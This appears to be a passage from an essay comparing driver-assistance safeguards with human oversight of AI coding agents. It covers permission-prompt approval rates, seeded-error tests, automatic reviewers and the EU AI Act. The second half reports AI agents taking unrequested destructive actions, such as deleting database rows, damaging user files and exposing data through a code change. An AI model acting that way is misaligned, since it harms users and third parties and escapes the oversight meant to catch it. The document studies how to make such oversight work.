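The original text of Regulation 171 forbids systems from letting drivers set a standing margin above the speed limit. If the car detects a new limit below its set speed, it must lower the set speed automatically, although manufacturers may let the driver reject the change. Under a rule like this, the car in the Philadelphia work zone would have lowered its set speed, provided that it read the sign and the driver didn't reject the change.

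A 2026 draft listed by GlobalAutoRegs would also loosen the limits on where a system may run, allowing hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. When delegates discussed the idea in May, China objected that it didn't fit China's road classification, and Norway asked what the safety benefits would be, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Norway was right to ask, because Regulation 171 defines a highway as a road that bars pedestrians and cyclists and physically separates oncoming traffic, both of which protect people when a driver isn't watching. Extending the feature to other roads gives up some of that protection for every user.

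### Emergency braking that drivers can switch off

Ford drivers can switch off automatic emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, though emergency braking resets to on the next time the car starts. The NTSB wants Ford to make BlueCruise in new vehicles work only when emergency braking is switched on, and wants federal guidelines to cover other makers.

Requiring emergency braking to stay on while the car steers itself is one of the easiest safeguards to justify applying to every driver. Drivers who dislike emergency braking could still turn it off and steer for themselves, losing only the convenience of automated steering. People in the path of an inattentive driver would benefit most.

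The requirement probably wouldn't have prevented either BlueCruise crash, though. NTSB concluded that the cars' collision avoidance systems likely couldn't handle the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness. A recent federal safety standard covers these situations, so the requirement should become more useful as new cars meet the standard.

UNECE requires cars with partial automation to have emergency braking, and the automation may not suppress it while it is active. The car's other safety systems must also be "functional" before the automation can start. A manufacturer could perhaps argue that emergency braking is still functional when the driver has switched it off, so it would be better for the rules to exclude that interpretation explicitly.

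### Refusing a drunk driver

Ford designed its monitoring system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or impairment, so the system could not block the drunk driver in Philadelphia from using BlueCruise. But if it had blocked only the automation, she could still have driven home manually, possibly with worse results.

NTSB's recommendation avoids this problem by covering the whole car. NTSB asks NHTSA to require all new vehicles to have systems capable of "preventing or limiting vehicle operation" when the driver is impaired, using alcohol detection, advanced driver monitoring or both. The detection must be passive, meaning the driver doesn't have to blow into a tube. The agency first made the recommendation in 2022 and repeated it in 2026, when it also criticized NHTSA for missing a legal deadline to require such technology.

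Sober drivers would notice a passive detector only when it was wrong, but even a low error rate would affect many of them. Suppose that the driver is drunk on 1,000 of 1 million trips. A detector that catches 95% of drunk drivers and wrongly flags one sober driver in 1,000 would stop 950 drunk drivers and 999 sober ones. More than half of the people stopped would be sober, and some would be stranded late at night. If the detector wrongly flagged only one sober driver in 10,000, fewer than 10% of the people stopped would be sober.

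The NTSB's wording allows for limits short of refusing to drive. For instance, a car that was only fairly sure its driver was drunk could cap its speed, and refuse to drive only on stronger evidence. Applying the technology to everyone is reasonable if the error rate is low enough, because a drunk driver is a poor judge of whether to switch it on.

### Lockouts and suspensions

A lockout stops drivers from using the feature while they may still be unfit to supervise it, whereas a suspension continues after they have recovered and is meant to change their habit of inattention. GM's lockout ends when the driver restarts the car. Tesla's recall update added suspensions, and RDW says that persistent inattention also makes the system temporarily unavailable in Europe.

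The original Regulation 171 sets a weak minimum. A lockout becomes compulsory only after more than one emergency stopping procedure, so a driver could sleep until the car stopped, wake up and switch the system on again without restarting the car. UNECE records a proposal from ETSC on repeated or prolonged disengagement in July 2024, and a compromise on lockouts from Japan and the United Kingdom that September. Euro NCAP is stricter. In *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems*, it judged the Volvo EX30's approach unsafe because the car never locked drivers out, even after repeated hands-off alerts.

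The designer has to choose how many failures to allow before a suspension and over what distance to count them. The next table shows each driver's chance of being suspended during a given 1,000 miles under two possible limits. The escalation rates are invented, like those in the earlier example, and escalations are assumed to occur at random.

| Driver | Average escalations per 1,000 miles | Suspended after 5 | Suspended after 12 |
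|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.2% | almost never |
| Average | 6 | 71% | 2% |
| Inattentive | 14.6 | 99.9% | 79% |

The lower limit catches nearly every inattentive driver but also suspends most average ones. The higher limit is much more selective but lets an inattentive driver ignore 11 reminders before suspension. Counting escalations over a set distance is important because, if they never expired, the careful driver would also reach 12 after about 13,000 miles.

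A suspension measured in days affects drivers unequally. A week without the feature is a nuisance to someone who commutes with it every day, but someone who uses it only for a monthly trip to see family may not notice. A suspension measured in miles driven would affect them more equally. Either way, the maker should tell drivers what they did and how many failures they have left, since a penalty can't change a habit if the driver doesn't know the reason for the penalty.

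There is little good evidence that losing the feature makes people more attentive later. Lockouts became rarer during the Autopilot study, but the drivers may have learned mainly when to nudge the wheel. In the *Benavides* case, an earlier lockout did not stop the driver from reaching for his phone.

Carmakers may already have the records they need to investigate whether suspending the feature changes how much drivers watch the road. If a suspension follows the twelfth escalation, drivers who stopped at 11 should be very similar to those who reached 12. A clear difference in how much the two groups watched the road afterward would suggest that the suspension had an effect. NTSB's recommendations would help outsiders do some of this work, because they include a requirement for cars to record when the system denies activation.

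ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* makes the more basic objection that people supervise these systems less well as the systems appear more capable. If so, suspensions would remove the worst offenders for a while but do little about the gradual decline in everyone else's supervision. That is a good reason to combine suspensions with limits on where and how fast the feature can be used, which apply before a driver fails.

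### The drowsy driver

Drowsiness is the hardest case, because withdrawing the feature leaves a sleepy person steering, while offering it makes falling asleep easier. Tesla has chosen to offer it. Besides displaying the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", its cars reportedly began suggesting to drivers who wandered out of their lane that they let the system assist.

In a September 2026 letter to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi accepted that a message advising an alert driver to use the feature after a momentary drift was "one thing", but argued that one encouraging a driver to use it when the car had just found them drowsy was different. According to his office, he also asked what findings would lead NHTSA to treat Tesla's driver monitoring as a safety defect, and requested an answer by September 30.

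Tesla reports 67% fewer "fatigue events" on highways with Full Self-Driving than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features, which seems to support its approach. But Tesla acknowledges that its fleet studies don't control for the time of day, a serious omission in a study of fatigue. If people use the system mostly for daytime trips and drive manually late at night, there would be fewer fatigue events with the system on even if it did nothing for tiredness. The figure also doesn't measure what happens after the car has invited an already drowsy driver to switch the system on.

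The effect of the invitation depends on how far the person then drives. Suppose a drowsy driver is 10 miles from a rest area and 60 miles from home. Say the driver's risk is 4 points per mile when driving by hand and 2 with partial automation, which at least keeps the car in its lane.

| What the driver does | By hand | With partial automation |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the rest area | 40 | 20 |
| Continues home | 240 | 120 |

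If 80% of drowsy drivers would stop at the rest area without the feature, the group's average risk is 80 points. Assuming automation halves the risk for those who keep driving, offering the feature cuts the average to 40 if the same share still stop. But if the offer makes some drivers feel safe enough to continue, and only 60% stop, the average returns to 80. If even fewer stop, the offer increases the risk. Halving the risk is a generous assumption for drivers who fall fully asleep, because nobody is then supervising the car.

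A better message would be "Take a break at the next exit". The car would keep steering until then, and the driver could not switch the assistance back on without a proper rest. In the example, if 80% of drivers still stopped and the others had to continue by hand, the average risk would be 60. That is better than unlimited assistance if fewer than 60% of drivers would have stopped anyway, and worse if more would have. Since nobody has published figures on how such messages affect stopping, the limited offer seems the safer choice. However, it requires the car to recognize drowsiness, which current systems do unreliably.

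When a driver no longer responds, the car needs to make a controlled stop. Both Tesla's system and Regulation 171 provide for one, and returning control to someone who is asleep would be worse. But a car that stops in its lane becomes the kind of obstacle that both BlueCruise cars hit. The NTSB thinks the Honda in San Antonio may have been stopped in the center lane because its driver was impaired by alcohol.

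Regulation 171 partly deals with this danger. A system that can make lane changes the driver confirms must also be able to change lanes during an emergency stop on a highway, and it should aim for a slower lane or the emergency lane where that is possible and safe. Simpler systems don't have to do this, so some drowsy drivers will still end up stopped in a traffic lane, where their safety will depend on whether the driver behind is watching the road.

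## Overseeing AI tools when some users barely check them

Someone supervising an AI coding agent has much the same job as a driver using partial automation. The agent, a program built on a language model, writes code and runs commands on the user's computer, and it often asks permission first. Nearly all of its hundreds of requests are harmless, but the user has to catch the occasional action that would delete a database or publish a password. People grow complacent at this kind of task when the machine is usually right.

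Companies that make AI agents must therefore decide, as carmakers do, whether to design safeguards for users who barely check the agent's work, for ordinary users, or for each user individually.

### How often people click yes

The largest published figures are for Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they are willing to refuse when the decision is bigger, though some of those rejections may be matters of taste.

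Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

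Developers may be more careful with their own code than the testers, who had nothing of their own to lose. The fall during the session may also overstate the effect of fatigue, because people who approve everything quickly could reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic had a reason to publish unflattering figures about human reviewers, because it was announcing software that replaces most prompts. Still, people who caught dangerous commands four times as often as these testers would approve nearly half of them.

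Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were only slightly less likely to do this (61%, compared with 67% of the others). A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so code review can miss the harm.

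Experienced users check fewer individual actions. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, reports that new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Anthropic cautions, in its own text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code asked about each action by default, so part of the rise may come from people changing a setting that never suited them. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%. They may have been watching the work as a whole instead of approving each step. That is a reasonable way to supervise, but it can't prevent a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

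Code review shows a similar drift. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written contributions to public software projects. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so the AI-written code may have improved, or the reviewers may have learned that it deserved more trust. A general loosening of standards is unlikely, because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months.

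### Whether the careless users are a small group

Yu and colleagues found that 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change. In the developer survey, Wu and colleagues compared how much autonomy developers gave their agents across 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between kinds of work explained 2.1%.

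Those figures are developers' self-reports, and a developer who grants a tool autonomy may still check its work. The survey may also understate carelessness. The researchers sensibly excluded 251 people who had finished too quickly, to keep out junk responses, but this may have removed some of the people who click through everything.

Experiments on AI advice give a better idea of who checks less. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Twelve of the 50 suggestions were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

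| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that measured only ordinary performance would not have known which radiologists could catch a mistake. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a smaller gap between tutors and online participants judging tutoring questions. When the AI showed only a wrong label, tutors chose wrongly 66% of the time and online participants did so 75.5% of the time.

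Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven questions whose intuitive answer is wrong. About two-thirds of them could consult an AI assistant, which randomly gave either the right answer or the intuitive wrong one. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. This figure overstates the assistant's influence, because people often got the questions wrong without it. Accuracy is a fairer measure, and it fell from 45.8% among people working alone to 31.5% on questions where the assistant was wrong. Across three experiments, people deferred more if they trusted AI more, disliked effortful thinking or scored lower on a short intelligence test. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not remove the effect.

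None of these studies shows how much of the total harm comes from the least careful users. To illustrate what a designer would need to know, suppose 90 users of an agent catch 90% of harmful actions, 10 users catch only 20%, and both groups approve the harmful actions they don't catch.

| | All users run equally many actions | The ten run three times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Average catch rate across users | 83% | 83% |
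| Share of all harmful actions caught | 83% | 72.5% |
| Misses by the 90 careful users | 9 | 9 |
| Misses by the 10 careless users | 8 | 24 |
| Careless users' share of misses | 47% | 73% |

The average of 83% sounds respectable and is the same in both columns, so the company would not notice the difference from the average alone. The second column is plausible because people who don't stop to read can get through more work. Raising the ten careless users' catch rate from 20% to 60% would prevent 4 misses in the first column and 12 in the second. Raising the other users' rate from 90% to 95% would prevent 4.5 in either column.

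Anthropic's testers were very different from this group, since 86% of them approved the dangerous command. If real users behave like the testers, the ordinary user is nearly as inattentive as the least vigilant one, and it hardly matters which of them the company designs for. But each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the experiment can't show whether a careful 13.6% would always refuse or every tester would refuse 13.6% of the time. If each tester saw two dangerous prompts, 13.6% would refuse both in the first case and about 2% in the second.

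### When nobody checks

Unchecked actions by AI agents have caused damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, for example by showing a short command that ran a much longer script. Some reports involved both. People choose which mishaps to report, so these numbers don't measure how often agents cause harm.

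ADI Pod (2026), a podcast's blog, describes a case at Meta in which an engineer asked for help on an internal forum and an AI agent replied with a code change. The engineer applied the change, and company and user data was exposed for two hours. As in the BlueCruise crashes, some of the people at risk had no part in the decision.

Anthropic studied sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose their own settings, and an AI model graded the harm, so the difference may not be entirely due to the type of review. The result still suggests that having a person approve each action is a weak protection in practice.

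### Testing whether a reviewer is paying attention

A carmaker can point a camera at the driver's eyes. The maker of an AI tool can easily record how long a prompt stays on the screen, but this measures attention about as poorly as steering torque does. A user who approves a long command after a fifth of a second hasn't read it, but a ten-minute delay may only mean that the user was away from the screen. In the study of code reviewers, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 even as comments became fewer, probably because the queue was longer.

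Seeded errors are a much better test. The company occasionally shows users a fake dangerous request and records whether they refuse it, as Anthropic did with its testers. Nobody could safely test drivers this way on a public road, because the car would have to stage an emergency.

In the example with 100 users, suppose the company shows each user five fake requests and flags anyone who approves at least three. It would flag about nine of the ten careless users and, on average, fewer than one of the 90 careful ones. If one prompt in a hundred is fake, the test would take 500 prompts, which a heavy user might see within a week or two. A carmaker that relied on crashes and near-crashes would need much longer to identify careless drivers this accurately.

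If people like Anthropic's testers were all equally inattentive, the same rule would flag about 98% of them. That would show the company that its prompts don't work, and targeting individuals would be pointless. Users might also learn to recognize the fake requests and keep approving the real ones, much as drivers learned to satisfy attention reminders, so the fakes would have to resemble real mistakes and change often.

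### Asking fewer questions

The argument for designing around ordinary users is that too many prompts train people to click through them. This argument is stronger for AI agents than for cars. Volunteers in the month-long Autopilot study responded to reminders faster as time went on, whereas Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. A car normally issues an attention reminder only when it detects signs of inattention, but an agent's prompts appear however attentive the user is.

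Annoyed users can also turn off the safeguard and keep the automation. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Turning off an agent's prompts leaves the user with even less to do than before, whereas a driver who gives up partial automation to escape the alerts has to steer.

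*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a reviewer about every action can be less safe than asking about fewer. It bases this on a model of a reviewer who tires, not on tests of human reviewers, but a hypothetical example shows how it could happen. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, 4 of them harmful, and software picks out the 20 riskiest, which include 3 of the 4. If a user catches 80% of harmful requests when asked 20 times but only 40% when asked 200 times, the shorter list catches 2.4 harmful actions on average and the full list 1.6. A user who never tires and always catches 80% would do better with the full list, catching 3.2 on average.

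Designing for the least vigilant users could therefore mean asking them fewer questions, whereas in a car it usually means alerting them earlier. How well this works depends on how well the software picks out the risky actions, which is difficult partly because people don't fully agree on what is risky. When reviewers in the same paper labeled 125 agent actions by hand, their agreement was only moderate.

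Developers' preferences suggest where to keep the prompts. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous. The remaining prompts should also give people something to examine. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve some of the most dangerous types of action without close review.

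### Limiting what the agent may do

Since August 2026, Anthropic has been making an automatic reviewer the default for many Claude Code users, in place of most prompts. The reviewer is a separate AI model that checks the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the commands they were shown. It resembles automatic emergency braking more than driver monitoring, because it checks for hazards rather than whether the user is paying attention. It applies the same standard to everyone, so it protects the least vigilant users without anyone having to identify them.

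An automated reviewer may not be an improvement for careful users. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If the 100 users in the example relied entirely on a reviewer with that miss rate, there would be 17 misses at equal use, the same as before, but the careless users would be much safer and the careful ones somewhat less safe. If the ten careless users ran three times as many actions, misses would fall from 33 to about 20. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems.

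An adaptive safeguard would instead give each user's agent more or less freedom. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype coding agent that records which commands its user approves, rejects or corrects, and adjusts how often it asks for help. Its designers have not yet tested it in a user study. A user who approves everything without reading could produce the same record as one who reads everything and finds no fault, so the agent may ask the careless user even less often. Seeded errors could distinguish the two. A tighten-only rule would also help, because the agent could not skip the minimum checks even if the user had a clean record.

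An agent's permissions can depend on the task instead of the user. An agent could edit files freely inside a project but need approval to access a live database. Anthropic's automatic reviewer is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. To go ahead, the user must switch to another mode or run the command personally. Like a cap on a car's speed, this kind of limit works even when the company doesn't know how closely the user is paying attention.

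### Where the comparison with driving fails

A moving car can't wait for its driver to respond, so the designer has to decide how soon to alert the driver and what the car should do if the driver doesn't react. An AI agent can usually wait. If it asks to delete a database and the user doesn't answer, it can leave the database alone until morning. Waiting can cause problems when someone is paying for the work or a repair is urgent, but it rarely creates a new danger, as stopping a car in a traffic lane does. Makers of AI tools can therefore set much stricter rules for the few actions that matter most.

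Many mistakes are also reversible. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a separate check, partly because programmers keep earlier versions and can inspect the changes. An agent can also work in a sandbox, a restricted environment that prevents its mistakes from affecting the rest of the computer. But restoring a backup can't undo a password leak, and sandboxes are less useful when the agent needs access to the internet or other systems. This is a good reason to base safeguards more on what an action could do than on how many prompts the average user reads.

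A second reviewer can check an agent's work, whereas a car rarely has anyone else ready to take the wheel. If the company in the example sent the careless users' requests to another user chosen at random, the miss rate on those requests would fall from 80% to about 14%, provided that the second person judged independently. But two people as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would together catch only about 25% of dangerous commands. The testers also added little to the automatic reviewer, catching only six of the 116 commands it allowed.

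The largest difference from driving is that attention is harder to observe and does less good. A driver who looks up will generally recognize a stopped truck, but a user can read every word of a command and still not know what it will do. Dratsch's radiologists presumably looked at the mammograms before accepting the wrong suggestions. Even a system that detected inattention perfectly would not prevent these mistakes. Some users who appear least vigilant may need a clearer explanation or a more qualified colleague, and another reminder to concentrate would not help them.

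### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse. High-risk systems include certain uses in areas such as education and criminal justice, but usually not ordinary coding agents. The people overseeing a system must be able to override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

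These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of December 2, 2027, for the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, and August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2, 2026, as the original start date for the Annex III rules.

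Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act's article on human oversight explicitly requires only awareness of the bias. They worry that makers will just add a notice, and argue that "effective" oversight should require measures that make the bias less likely. The developer survey lends some support to that worry. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions this way, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

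The maker also only partly controls users' awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, conscientiousness, training and workload among the causes of automation bias, and the organization that uses the system controls several of these. They also note that reviewers who hear constant warnings about over-reliance may start rejecting good output. Article 14 doesn't mention that error, although wrongly rejecting a recommendation could also harm someone, such as a patient or a job applicant.

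UN Regulation 171 lets a driver look away from the road for at most 5 seconds before a prompt to look back, but Article 14 contains no comparable number. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that effective oversight remains difficult to define or test for. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias. They suggest that experts could examine the timing of a reviewer's decisions for signs of inattention. Seeded errors would be stronger evidence, because the right answer is known and the same reviewer can be tested over many decisions.
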